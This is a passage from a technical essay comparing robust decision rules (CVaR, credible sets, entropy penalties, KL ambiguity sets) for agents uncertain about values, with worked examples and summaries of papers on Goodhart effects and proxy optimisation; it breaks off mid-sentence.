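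The optimality argument assumes that the posterior is right. If all three options are truly worth zero, as in Smith and Winkler's original example, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The earlier agent, which halves its estimates, then expects about 0.42 and gets nothing, so its prior only halves the disappointment.

An agent could notice such a pattern and correct for it. Demski calls an agent's estimates calibrated when there is no systematic way to improve them by moving them up or down according to their size. In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski imagines that options with estimates above 0.99 have usually turned out to be worth about 0.5. A calibrated agent would mark them down and might choose one with an estimate of 0.989 instead. Bayes' rule guarantees this correction if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, an assumption statisticians call realizability.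 Otherwise, there may be no hypothesis that describes the error, and the agent's beliefs may never settle. Even calibration only corrects errors that the agent has had a chance to observe, and an optimizer looks for extreme options that it has rarely or never tried.

Demski also argues that the true hypothesis needs a probability above one half to guarantee that the agent takes it into account at all, so including it among the hypotheses is not enough. Suppose that all scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the true hypothesis has probability w. An option that scores 0 under the true hypothesis and 1 under all the others averages 1 − w, while an option with the reverse scores averages w. If w is less than one half, the agent prefers the first option, even though its true score is 0. This is a worst case, and Demski expects plausible hypotheses to overlap because they all have to fit the same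 evidence. Demski suggests defining that overlap formally to see which assumptions would rule the problem out, and thinks reasonable ones may exist.

Armstrong replied in the comments with three points:

- Realizability is necessary, but designers can secure it by defining human values as whatever a specified process constructs from observations and some normative assumptions. The right answer is then among the possible outputs by definition, provided that the set is large enough.
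- The agent does not have to foresee every problem. It needs values that would recognize a problem as one if it arose.
- The threshold of one half applies only if true value is roughly linear in resources. If losing one key variable is catastrophic under the true hypothesis, the agent will probably protect that variable even when w is small.

The third point works when the scores have the right sizes. Suppose w is 0.1, and giving up the variable loses 1000 points under the truth but gains 50 under every other hypothesis. The loss lowers the average by 100 and the gains raise it by 45, so the agent keeps the variable. But if designers put all hypotheses on a scale from 0 to 1 to make them comparable, no loss under the truth can lower the average by more than 0.1. The protection then fails whenever the other hypotheses gain more than about 0.11 on average. The first point is also weaker than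 it looks, because it puts the right answer in the set by defining what counts as right, which moves the uncertainty to the choice of process.

Demski answered that people may not have an exact utility function, so a method that doesn't assume one might be more robust. He and Armstrong agreed that including more uncertainty reduces the problem, but Armstrong wrote that it was unclear whether the problem could be completely resolved.

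Demski concluded only that the case for maximizing expected value "is not clear", not that agents should stop doing it. One alternative mentioned in the same discussion is to raise an option's score under each hypothesis to the power of that hypothesis's probability, then multiply the results. Suppose one option scores 100 under a hypothesis with probability 0.9 and 0 under another with probability 0.1, while a second option scores 50 under both. The first option has the higher average, 90 to 50, but the second has the higher product, 50 to 0. However, the product doesn't work with negative scores, and it depends heavily on where the zero is set on each hypothesis's scale.

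### What each rule insures against

If the posterior may be wrong, the worst-case rules become a form of insurance. Suppose that p is the agent's posterior and p* is the one it should have had. If p* raises no hypothesis's probability more than twentyfold, it is among the distributions open to the CVaR adversary at 5%, so

$$\sum_i p^*_i\,x_i\;\ge\;\text{CVaR}_{5\%}(X)\quad\text{for every option}$$

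CVaR is thus a floor on an option's corrected expected value. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves a related result for sequential decisions, where the uncertainty is about facts. The CVaR of an agent's cost equals the highest expected cost an adversary can cause by altering the probabilities of events within a budget for the whole run. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this equivalence to train agents that can tolerate errors in their model of the environment.

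A hard set protects against different errors. If a corrected posterior puts all its probability inside the set, an option's expected value is at least its minimum over the set, however large the correction. This guarantee fails if any probability lies outside the set, as some of the agent's own posterior does when the set is a credible set. In the running example, an option that scores 20 under H1 to H4 and −10,000 under H5 has a minimum of 20 in the 95% credible set, but its expected value is about −80.

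The next table shows four possible corrections to the posterior in the example. The CVaR floors are −226 for Bold and 6 for Moderate, and the credible set's floors are 20 and 40.

| Corrected posterior | Largest rise | Bold's expected value | Moderate's expected value | CVaR floors | Credible-set floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 is certain | 9-fold | 20 | 40 | Hold | Hold |
| H5 has 0.10, others shrink in proportion | 10-fold | −26.6 | 38.9 | Hold | Fail |
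| H4 is certain | 33-fold | −50 | 30 | Hold by luck | Fail |
| H5 is certain | 100-fold | −1000 | −100 | Fail | Fail |

CVaR covers more of these cases because H1, H2 and H3 each have a probability above 0.05. If there were a hundred equally probable hypotheses, a credible set of ninety-five would still cover the case where we learn for certain that one of its members is true. CVaR at 5% would not cover that case, because the hypothesis's probability would rise a hundredfold.

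A valid floor does not always lead to a better choice. When H5 has a probability of 0.10, the agent with the credible set chooses Moderate, which has an expected value of 38.9, slightly below its floor of 40. The CVaR agent's floors are all correct, but it chooses Cautious, which has an expected value of 10. The averaging agent uses the uncorrected posterior and chooses Bold, which has an expected value of −26.6. The average is safer when scores are less extreme. If the correction moves a share d of the probability from some hypotheses to others, an option's expected value changes by at most d times the gap between its best and worst scores. Here d is 0.09 and Bold's gap is 1,100, so the limit is 99 points, and Bold's expected value falls by about 97.

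Whether a twentyfold cap is generous depends on the source of the error. If designers set one hypothesis's prior too low by a factor of up to 20, CVaR at 5% covers the mistake, because correcting it raises that hypothesis's probability at most twentyfold and lowers the others. A faulty assumption about how evidence relates to values is more dangerous because its effects accumulate. If each observation wrongly reduces the odds of H5 by a factor of 1.5, eight observations reduce them about 26-fold. A posterior of 0.01 should then have been about 0.21, just above the 0.20 that the cap allows.

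### When every hypothesis misses something

Neither rule helps with a hypothesis whose posterior probability is zero. Reweighting that probability by a factor of twenty leaves it at zero, and a credible set need not include the hypothesis. The posterior average also gives it no weight.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example of the harm this can do. True value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and neither can be negative. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The world starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6, and the best possible total is about 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends up with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so the total falls to about 4.25. If every feature uses up resources and the proxy always rises with the features it includes, a general condition Neth takes from earlier work, optimization eventually drives all the omitted features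 to their lowest levels.

The agent now has two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, only happiness has value, and the score is x. Under hypothesis B, beauty also has value, measured from its current level of 3, and the score is x + y − 3. If B has probability zero, the average, the credible set and CVaR all lead the agent to eliminate beauty. If B has probability 0.05, the 95% credible set contains only A, so the agent still eliminates beauty. Averaging gives the same result, though the agent would keep some beauty if B's probability were above 1/19, or about 0.053. CVaR at 5% can put all the weight on B, so the agent keeps beauty at 3 and raises happiness to about 3.58, for a total of 6.58. This result depends on B's zero point. If B's score were x + y, it would never be lower than A's, so the adversary would always choose A and the agent would eliminate beauty.

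Neth also considers the reply that a rational agent needs only coherent preferences. An agent that satisfies the axioms of expected utility maximizes some function, but the axioms don't restrict which one, so the agent could still destroy everything people care about. Using several proxies helps, but all of them may omit the same feature if nobody can measure it.

### Sets of models built from a posterior

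Some work in operations research tries to combine a posterior with a worst case that extends beyond it. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, study decisions where the cost of each outcome is known but the process that generates outcomes, such as customer demand, is not. The agent has a posterior over models of that process, builds a set of distributions near those models, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution in the set.

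They measure nearness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a distribution q and a reference p is the average under q of log(q/p). For a sense of scale, raising H5 from 0.01 to 0.20 in the running example, while shrinking the others in proportion, gives a divergence of about 0.43. One version of the set contains every distribution within a distance ε of the posterior predictive, which is the average of the models' predictions. The other contains every distribution whose average distance from the individual models is at most ε. For the exponential family, a broad class that includes normal distributions, the average distance splits into two parts:

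$$E_\theta\big[\text{KL}(q,p_\theta)\big]=\text{KL}(q,\hat p)+G$$

Here p_θ is the model with parameters θ, p̂ is the model whose natural parameters are the posterior averages, and G measures how spread out the posterior is. The second set is therefore a ball around p̂ with radius ε − G, and it is empty if ε is less than G. For normal models with linear costs, this gives an exact formula for the worst case, so no sampling is needed.

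If the set contains the true process, the worst-case cost over the set is at least the true expected cost. This is the same floor guarantee that hard sets give. The radius needed to include the true process depends on that process, which is unknown, so the agent has to estimate the radius from data.

Dellaporta and her co-authors compared their two sets with an earlier Bayesian method that takes a worst case around each model and then averages over the posterior. In the first test, an agent chose how much stock to order, at a cost of 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit it was short. The agent learned from 20 observations of demand, and they repeated the test on 500 datasets. When five products had normally distributed demand, both new sets gave a better trade-off between average cost and variance than the earlier method. When the agent assumed normal demand but the real distribution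 was truncated, the second set did better if the calculation used 25 or 100 samples, but all the methods performed similarly with 900.

The second test used weekly returns on 28 stocks. The agent fitted its model to 52 weeks and held the resulting portfolio for the next 12, in 109 overlapping periods. The second set performed about as well as the earlier method, and the first set did worse than both. The second set took about a hundredth of a second to solve, compared with three to five seconds for the earlier method.

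Like CVaR, a KL set ignores any outcome to which the reference gives zero probability, since a distribution that allows that outcome is infinitely far from the reference. Even when the distance is finite, a wrong model may force the agent to enlarge the set so much to reach the truth that its decisions become too cautious. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, instead centre the set on a version of the posterior predictive that is less sensitive to errors in the model. They measure distance with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions under two distributions and can be finite even if one distribution allows outcomes that the other rules out. The new sets outperformed other Bayesian and data-based methods on the stock-ordering and portfolio problems under several kinds of misspecification.

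Both papers concern models of how data arise, with known costs. An agent with uncertain values has no such known costs. It can compare observed demand with its model's predictions, but it never observes true value directly. A similar method might reduce the influence of mistaken human comparisons on a posterior over values, since those are data too. An error that affects all the comparisons in the same way would be much harder to correct, such as when an important feature is hidden from everyone making them.

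## Who is admitted, and how cautious the result is

Even with the same posterior, the credible set and CVaR can include different hypotheses. An agent judges every option by the same credible set, whereas under CVaR it selects the tail separately for each option. H5 determined the verdict on Bold, but it would not affect the CVaR of an option that did worst under H1.

The agent chooses a credible set without looking at the options, so it has to rank hypotheses some other way, usually by probability. Ranking by probability makes the result depend on how the designers happened to list the hypotheses.

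### Splitting one hypothesis into many

Suppose the designers describe H1 in more detail and replace it with 120 variants, each with a probability of 0.005. The variants differ in wording or in matters that no available option affects, so they all give the options the same scores as H1 did, and the agent's beliefs about the options don't change.

But the 95% credible set has changed. H5 has a probability of 0.01, so it ranks above every variant of H1. The agent admits H2, H3, H4 and H5, which have a total probability of 0.40, and then 110 of the variants to reach 0.95. The lowest scores in the set are now −1000 for Bold, −100 for Moderate and 10 for Cautious, so the agent switches from Moderate to Cautious.

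CVaR stays the same, because the 120 variants together have the same cap as H1 had, and the worst 5% of the posterior still consists of H5, H4 and part of H3. Moderate still scores 6 and Bold −226. In general, CVaR depends only on how probable each score is, not on how many hypotheses produce it.

The guardrail paper's cutoff can go wrong in another way. It keeps a hypothesis if that hypothesis has at least a share κ of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. With κ = 0.02, the cutoff keeps H1 to H4 before H1 is split into 120 variants. After the split, it keeps H2 to H5 and rejects every variant, because even the first has a share of only 0.005/0.405, or about 0.012. The agent then ignores a view that it considers 60% probable. This doesn't contradict the theorem behind the cutoff, which requires κ to be below the accepted failure probability times the prior of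 the true hypothesis. Each variant has only a 120th of H1's prior, so the designers would have to lower κ to match.

An agent could avoid the problem by merging hypotheses that score every option identically before it forms the set, but this fails if the variants differ even slightly on any option. CVaR is also sensitive to how designers divide the hypotheses. If they give every hypothesis on their list the same prior, splitting H1 changes the probabilities, which affects every rule that uses them. If the designers replaced H3 and H5, which disagree, with a single hypothesis that had the pair's combined probability and average scores, Moderate's CVaR would rise from 6 to about 28, and Moderate would beat Cautious.

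The same thing happens when the hypotheses form a continuum. The usual credible set is then a highest-density region, which contains the points where the probability density is greatest. Suppose the planner with a road and a wetland has a normal posterior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, over the logarithm of the wetland's price per hectare. The 95% region for the logarithm runs from −1.96 to 1.96, which means prices from 0.14 to 7.10. The 95% region for the price itself runs from 0.03 to 5.19, because equal steps in the logarithm are unequal steps in price, which changes the density. A road that saves 100 hours and destroys 10 hectares has a worst case of 29 in the first region and 48 in the second. Its CVaR is about 14 either way.

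### How the number of uncertain weights matters

A fixed set also has to allow for every direction in which the agent's values might be wrong, even though usually only one combination of errors affects a single option. This effect is easy to calculate when the posterior is Gaussian.

Let the agent be unsure about d value weights w, with posterior mean μ and covariance Σ. An option with features φ has value w · φ, which is then normally distributed with mean m = μ · φ and standard deviation s = √(φᵀΣφ). As with any Gaussian value, the option's VaR at the 5% level is m − 1.645s and its CVaR is m − 2.06s. (The 2.06 is the standard normal density at the cutoff, 0.1031, divided by 0.05.)

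For the credible set, write w = μ + Σ^{1/2}u, where the d components of u are independent standard normal variables. The highest-density region contains every u whose length is at most some radius r, which makes it an ellipsoid in terms of w. The worst u for an option points directly against Σ^{1/2}φ, a vector of length s, so

$$\min_{|u|\le r}\;\big(\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}u\big)\cdot\varphi\;=\;m-r\,s$$

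The radius r must be large enough to enclose 95% of the posterior. The squared length of u is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, so it has a chi-squared distribution with mean d. So r is the square root of that distribution's 95th percentile, which is a little more than √d for large d.

All three rules therefore score an option as its mean minus k standard deviations, with these values of k:

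| Rule | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 5% | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| CVaR at 5% | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 95% credible ellipsoid | 1.96 | 4.28 | 11.15 |

With one uncertain weight, CVaR is slightly more cautious than the credible set, as it was in the running example. With two or more weights, the credible set is more cautious. With ten weights, the posterior probability that an option does worse than its minimum over the ellipsoid is about one in 100,000. With a hundred, it is less than one in 10²⁸. The "95%" describes the set, so it is a poor guide to how cautious the agent will be about any particular option.

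The extra weights can change the agent's choice even if they are irrelevant to both options. Suppose one option has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, another has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4, and both depend on a single uncertain weight. Their worst-case scores over the credible interval are 60.8 and 42.2, so the agent takes the first. If the designers add nine uncertain weights for things that neither option affects, the scores become 14.4 and 32.9, and the agent takes the second. The CVaR scores are 58.7 and 41.7 with or without the extra weights.

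CVaR can also be written as a hard worst case over averaged weights. Here the set of averages is an ellipsoid of radius 2.06, whatever the number of weights d. With ten weights, that ellipsoid holds only about 6% of the posterior, so it probably doesn't contain the true weights. Such a set can still give a good floor for each option, since each option's true value is at least its CVaR with probability 0.98.

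A designer who finds the credible set too cautious can use one that holds less than 95% of the probability. In this Gaussian case, the credible-set rule and CVaR rank options identically for suitable settings. With ten weights, for example, the 95% ellipsoid ranks options as CVaR would with a tail of about 0.0025%. But to keep the same level of caution, the designer would have to choose a new percentage whenever the number of weights changed.

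### How small a set can be

In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) objected that a credible set gives a guarantee for all policies at once, when an agent that is unsure how its environment behaves needs one only for the policy it will follow. The best policy and the best set depend on each other, so their method alternates between them. It starts with one guess at how valuable each situation is and builds a set that is safe for that guess. It then finds the best policy for the set, adds that policy's values to the list of guesses, and rebuilds the set, repeating until the set is safe for the policy it has just found.

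In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gupta (2019) worked out how much smaller a set can be. Gupta requires only that any decision that satisfies a constraint for every parameter value in the set also satisfies it at the true value with posterior probability at least 95%. When the constraint is linear in the unknown parameters, this means each option's minimum over the set must be no higher than its VaR. As data accumulate, the posterior usually becomes nearly Gaussian, and the ellipsoid with radius 1.645 is then essentially the smallest convex set that meets this requirement.

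Every credible region must extend beyond that radius in at least one direction. The ellipsoid that holds exactly 95% has the radius in the last row of the table, and any region that fits inside a smaller ellipsoid of the same shape holds less than 95%. The ratio of the two radii at the 5% level is 1.70 for three parameters, 2.60 for ten and 3.41 for twenty, and it grows as the square root of the number of parameters.

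Gupta also built practical sets whose excess size does not grow with the number of parameters. One uses only the posterior's mean and covariance, and its radius at the 5% level is √19, or 4.36, for any posterior. That is 2.65 times the smallest radius, and larger than the credible ellipsoid's radius for a Gaussian posterior with ten or fewer parameters. Another set, for unknown probabilities of a known list of outcomes, is 1.49 times the smallest. By the same measure, the CVaR ellipsoid above is 1.25 times the smallest.

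Gupta tested portfolio choice by treating 72 months of returns on twelve industry portfolios as the true distribution and drawing a thousand samples of each size from it. The investor had to keep a measure of risk below 3%, with a 10% chance of exceeding that limit allowed. Portfolios optimized against the sample alone broke the limit about half the time. Those chosen using confidence regions, the non-Bayesian counterpart of credible regions, stayed well within the limit but earned little, and for some samples of around 250 draws the investor invested nothing. Portfolios chosen using the smaller sets stayed within the limit about 90% of the time and earned considerably more. Their results depended more on the prior when data were scarce, but the larger sets were preferable only when the prior was both strong and wrong.

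The larger set contains the truth with probability 0.95, so its floors hold with at least that probability for any value function, including ones that are not linear in the unknown weights. Suppose an agent tailors a plan to its estimate of a hundred weights, and the plan loses the squared length of u, so an error in any direction lowers its value. The 95% ellipsoid gives this plan a floor of −124. That is also its VaR, because the plan does worse than −124 exactly when the truth lies outside the ellipsoid. The credible set is not overcautious here, and CVaR is more cautious, at about −131. The smaller ellipsoid with radius 1.645 would give a floor of only −2.7. Gupta proves that any set that protects against a loss of this form must be about as large as a credible region.

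The larger set also protects the agent against choices that depend on the truth in ways the posterior does not capture. Gupta shows that the smaller sets' guarantee covers the chosen option if, given the data, the choice is independent of the true parameters. An agent that chooses by its posterior alone meets this condition. The condition may fail if several options tie and someone uses fresh data to break the tie, and it fails badly if an opponent who knows the true values makes the choice. The credible set's floors hold even in these cases, provided the set contains the truth.

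### A worked example and a test

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) extends Gupta's argument to sequential decisions. The agent knows the rewards but has to learn from recorded data how likely each action is to lead to each next state. With S possible next states, the unknown probabilities have S − 1 dimensions, because they must add up to 1. A credible region for them is therefore too large by a factor that grows roughly as √S. At the 5% level, the factor is about 1.9 for five states and 5.0 for fifty. At each step, the paper's method computes the VaR of an action's value directly from posterior samples, without building a set in advance. This is equivalent to using a set that depends on the current estimate of each state's value.

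One example of the problem is a single action that leads to one of three states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the three probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, so their means are 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048. The tail level is 20%. A credible region built from 100 samples allows the bad state a probability of 0.18, which gives the action a value of 0.025. The reported VaR is 0.17.

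The exact VaR is lower than the printed one. If p is the probability of the bad state, the expected reward is 0.25 − 1.25p, and under this posterior p exceeds x with probability (1 − x)²⁰. Setting that probability to 0.2 gives x = 0.077 and a VaR of 0.153. When p exceeds x, its average is x + (1 − x)/21 = 0.121, which gives a CVaR of 0.098. The printed VaR may be an estimate from samples, since an error of that size would not be surprising with a hundred of them. The conclusion still holds because the credible region's value is well below both the exact VaR and the exact CVaR. The expected reward falls below that value with a probability of about 2%, compared with 20% for the VaR.

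Much of this is due to the region's shape. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, use the same example and put the guarantee from their standard 80% set at −0.06. They then make the set narrower in the direction that affects the reward and wider in others. The new set has about the same volume and still holds about 80% of the posterior, but its guarantee is 0.16. (That figure must include some sampling or rounding error, because no set that holds 80% can guarantee more than the VaR of 0.153.) They argue that the important property of a set is its width in the direction that the decision depends on, rather than its volume. To reduce that width, the agent has to look at the decision first, so the set loses some of the independence from the options that a credible set is supposed to have.

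Lobo, Zick and colleagues tested their method on four problems: swimming up a river, managing an inventory, and two versions of pest control, one of which had a tenth as many posterior samples for training. The table shows the VaR of each policy's return at three tail levels, where higher is better. The credible-set column gives the best of the four credible-set methods they tried.

| Problem | Tail level | Their VaR method | Best credible set | Soft-Robust |
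|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 5% | 68.5 | 67.9 | 61.8 |
| River | 15% | 83.5 | 82.0 | 115.3 |
| River | 30% | 100.3 | 108.9 | 165.2 |
| Inventory | 5% | 458.0 | 454.1 | 460.6 |
| Inventory | 15% | 475.0 | 470.4 | 477.8 |
| Inventory | 30% | 483.1 | 481.1 | 484.5 |
| Pests, few samples | 5% | −3,102 | −5,290 | −3,647 |
| Pests, few samples | 15% | −1,878 | −3,286 | −2,053 |
| Pests, few samples | 30% | −1,118 | −2,252 | −692 |
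| Pests | 5% | −4,577 | −5,408 | −6,933 |
| Pests | 15% | −3,338 | −4,257 | −3,869 |
| Pests | 30% | −1,850 | −2,493 | −1,565 |

Soft-Robust did better than the best credible set in ten of the twelve comparisons. It lost on the river and the larger pest problem, two of the four comparisons at the 5% level, where caution should matter most. Lobo, Zick and colleagues describe the method as maximizing the mean of the expected returns. On that description it is the posterior average rather than a soft worst case, so the table does not compare credible sets with CVaR. It does show that a credible set can be so cautious that an agent that ignores risk often does better even in the bad cases.

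The test favours the paper's own method in some respects. It scores policies by VaR, which the method is designed to optimise, and it draws the test models from the same posterior as the training models, so it does not test what happens when the posterior is wrong. Some of the differences are also small compared with the reported uncertainty. The unknowns in the test are transition probabilities, whose errors can build up over many steps. When the values are uncertain and the environment is known, the Gaussian calculation above is the closer guide, with the number of value weights replacing the number of states.

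*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020), an earlier paper, tested a rule that does include CVaR. It uses "soft-robust" for a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. In a similar pest-control problem, with a 30% tail and equal weights on the mean and CVaR, the adversary can at most halve a model's probability or multiply it by 2.17. The policy that was best for the average model had the highest mean return but a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. The credible-set policy was safer but had a considerably lower mean return. The soft-robust policies balanced the mean and CVaR better, as expected, because they were optimized for that balance.

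### Worst cases over a sample

Many agents draw N hypotheses from the posterior and plan for the worst one drawn, as the lava robot did, instead of computing a credible set. Once the agent has drawn the sample, this is a hard rule. But unlike a credible set, sampling admits hypotheses by chance, in proportion to their probability. Splitting H1 into 120 identical variants therefore makes no difference, because the chance of drawing one of them is still 0.60.

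With 50 draws, H5 enters the sample with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The agent in the running example chooses Cautious if H5 is in the sample and almost always chooses Moderate otherwise. So two agents with the same posterior and the same rule can make different decisions because they drew different samples.

The average result over many samples has a simple form. Number the hypotheses from the one that scores an option worst to the one that scores it best, and let F_i be the total probability of the first i, with F_0 = 0. The worst draw is hypothesis i if none of the draws is worse than i but at least one is i itself. So the expected minimum is

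$$E[\min]=\sum_i q_i x_i,\qquad q_i=(1-F_{i-1})^N-(1-F_i)^N\;\le\;N p_i$$

The inequality holds because (1 − t)^N falls by at most N times any increase in t. The expected minimum is therefore a soft reweighting of the posterior that gives no hypothesis more than N times its probability. CVaR with a tail of 1/N is the worst average that this cap allows, so the expected minimum is never below it. With N = 50, the weights on H5, H4 and H3 are about 0.39, 0.48 and 0.13, which gives Moderate an expected minimum of −20, compared with a CVaR of −35 at 2%.

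Drawing more samples therefore makes the agent more cautious, whether or not the designers intend this. With 300 draws instead of 50, H5 enters the sample 95% of the time, and the agent nearly always chooses Cautious. As the number of draws grows, the rule approaches the worst case over every hypothesis with nonzero probability. An estimate of CVaR at a fixed tail level would instead converge to the true value.

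A sample can also miss combinations of bad cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of planning for the worst in their sample, both of which *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also describes. The robot can use the single hypothesis that is worst for a whole route, or pick the worst hypothesis separately at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that choosing at each step was substantially more robust in the lava maps. They suspected this was because the sample then needs only to include, for each type of terrain, a hypothesis in which that type is bad, whereas judging the whole route requires a single hypothesis that captures the worst case for every type at once.

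Suppose three types of terrain each have a 10% posterior probability of being terrible, independently of one another. A sample of 50 hypotheses has a 99.5% chance of including one in which a given type is terrible, but only a 5% chance of including one in which all three are. A robot that picks the worst case at each step will still treat a route across all three as if all were terrible, although that combination has a posterior probability of 0.001 and is probably not in the sample.

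## What an improbable hypothesis can do to the decision

In the running example, Moderate scores 20 to 50 points higher than Cautious under H1 to H4 but 110 points lower under H5, which has a posterior probability of 0.01. The choice between the two therefore depends on how much influence the agent gives H5.

With a credible set, H5 either has no effect on the agent's choice or determines it. At 95% coverage the set is {H1, H2, H3} and the agent chooses Moderate. At 99% the set also includes H4, which lowers Moderate's minimum from 40 to 30, but the agent still chooses Moderate. At 99.5% the set includes H5 and the agent switches to Cautious. Even a loss of a million points under H5 would not change the choice while H5 is outside the set. Once H5 is included, neither its probability nor the size of Cautious's advantage under it matters. If Moderate scored 9 under H5 instead of −100, the agent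 would still choose Cautious, giving up 20 to 50 points under the other hypotheses to gain one point under H5.

Under CVaR, H5's influence grows gradually. Let p be its probability, let L be Moderate's loss under it, and let H1 take whatever probability H5 gives up. As long as p is at most 0.02, the worst 5% consists of H5, H4 and part of H3, so

$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%}(\text{Moderate})=\frac{-pL+0.03(30)+(0.02-p)(40)}{0.05}=34-20\,p\,(L+40)$$

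With p = 0.01 and L = 100, this gives Moderate a score of 6, as before. Moderate ties with Cautious if the loss falls to 80 or the probability falls to about 0.0086. At a probability of 0.001, Moderate scores about 31 and wins easily. The factor of 20 is the density cap, which does not depend on the size of the loss.

### Charging the adversary for leaving the posterior

Another soft rule replaces the cap with a price. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, credits it to work by Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent in 2001. The adversary may choose any weights q, but pays θ points for each unit of KL divergence (also called relative entropy) from the posterior:

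$$V(X)=\min_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i x_i+\theta\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}\Big\}$$

A higher θ means the agent trusts its posterior more. As θ grows without limit, the rule approaches the expected value, and as θ falls to zero, it approaches the worst case over every hypothesis.

The minimum has an exact formula. Let Z be the sum of p_i exp(−x_i/θ) over all hypotheses, and let q*_i = p_i exp(−x_i/θ)/Z. Substituting these into the expression in braces turns it into −θ ln Z + θ KL(q, q*). The divergence is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so the adversary chooses q* and

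$$V(X)=-\theta\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{-x_i/\theta}$$

Javed and colleagues tried this exponential reweighting towards low scores in place of CVaR. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent apply it both to a prior over models and to the outcomes within one model. They repeat a description of the second use as a statistical version of Murphy's law.

At θ = 100, Moderate scores about 50, Cautious 10 and Bold about −540, so the agent chooses Moderate. H5 gets only 4.5% of the weight against Moderate but 99.8% against Bold. Under CVaR it gets 20% against both. When one loss is large enough to swamp the other terms, the formula reduces to

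$$V(X)\approx -L+\theta\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

From then on, each extra point of loss lowers the score by a full point, as if the hypothesis were certain. The hypothesis's low probability only raises the score by a fixed amount, θ ln(1/p), which is 460 points for a probability of 0.01 and 1,382 for a probability of one in a million.

The next table shows how large Moderate's loss under H5 has to be before Cautious overtakes it, for three probabilities of H5.

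| Rule | 1% | 0.1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible set, 95% | Never | Never | Never |
| Credible set, 99.5% | Any loss | Never | Never |
| CVaR at 5% | 80 | 1,160 | About 1.2 million |
| Entropy penalty, θ = 100 | 349 | 578 | 1,268 |
| Expected value | 4,380 | 44,340 | About 44 million |

Whenever the probability falls tenfold, the threshold rises about tenfold for CVaR and the expected value, but by only about 230 points for the entropy penalty. At this setting, the entropy-penalized agent is less cautious than the CVaR agent about a hypothesis with probability 0.01, but far more cautious about one with probability one in a million.

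Hansen and Sargent also consider replacing the penalty with a limit, so that the adversary can choose any distribution within a fixed divergence of the posterior. Suppose the limit is just loose enough to let the adversary raise H5 from 0.01 to 0.20, as CVaR at 5% does. The same limit would let the adversary raise a one-in-a-million hypothesis to about 0.044, while CVaR would allow only 0.00002. However large the loss grows, though, the limit keeps the hypothesis from becoming nearly certain.

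Unusually for a worst-case rule, the entropy-penalized rule ranks options exactly as an agent would that replaced each score x with −exp(−x/θ) and took the posterior average. Strzalecki shows that, within a broad family of rules where the adversary pays for its choice of distribution, only this rule satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a hypothesis that gives two options the same score cannot affect the choice between them. Neither a hard set nor CVaR satisfies it. Suppose the agent adds a hypothesis under which every option scores −2000. If that hypothesis is in the hard set, or has a probability of at least 5% under CVaR, all the options tie at −2000. Under the entropy penalty, the shared score does not affect the ranking. Someone who agrees with Armstrong that caution belongs in the value functions could therefore accept this rule as an average over functions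 with steeper losses.

### A set with a penalty for leaving it

An agent can also combine a set with a penalty. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, imagine a decision maker who has a set Q of probability distributions, each with a serious argument behind it, but who fears that none of them is right. The adversary can use any member of Q for free and pays to go further, according to the distance from the nearest member:

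$$V(X)=\min_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i x_i+\theta\min_{r\in Q}\text{KL}(q,r)\Big\}=\min_{r\in Q}\Big\{-\theta\ln\sum_i r_i\,e^{-x_i/\theta}\Big\}$$

In the second form, the agent applies the entropy penalty to each distribution in Q and takes the lowest result. This reduces to the previous rule if Q contains only the posterior, and to the ordinary worst case over Q if θ is infinite. Cerreia–Vioglio and his co-authors call the distributions outside Q a "protective belt".

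Their uncertainty is about facts, but the rule also applies to values if the hypotheses share a scale. Suppose two teams of designers start from different priors. One reaches the posterior in the running example, and the other gives H5 a probability of 0.10 and shrinks the rest in proportion. Moderate's lowest expected value across the two is 38.9. With the penalty at θ = 100, Moderate's score falls to 22.8, which still beats Cautious.

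Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that the ordinary worst case is the only version in which the agent always ranks one option at least as high as another when every member of Q gives it at least as high an expected value. They interpret such an agent as worrying about which member of Q is right, but not about whether any of them is. On that reading, an agent that takes the worst case over a credible set makes no allowance for the truth lying outside it.

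The belt does not help with a credible set, however. If Q consists of all distributions over {H1, H2, H3}, every member gives H4 and H5 zero probability. Any distribution that gives either of them positive probability is then infinitely far from Q, so its penalty is infinite and the adversary won't choose it. Within Q, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest-scoring hypothesis without penalty. The result is therefore the credible set's minimum, whatever θ is.

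To bring back the excluded hypotheses, designers need either a member of Q that gives them some probability or a different measure of distance. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues note that dropping one of their axioms permits distances that stay finite in such cases. One simple choice is to charge the adversary k points times the total probability that it places outside the set C. Then

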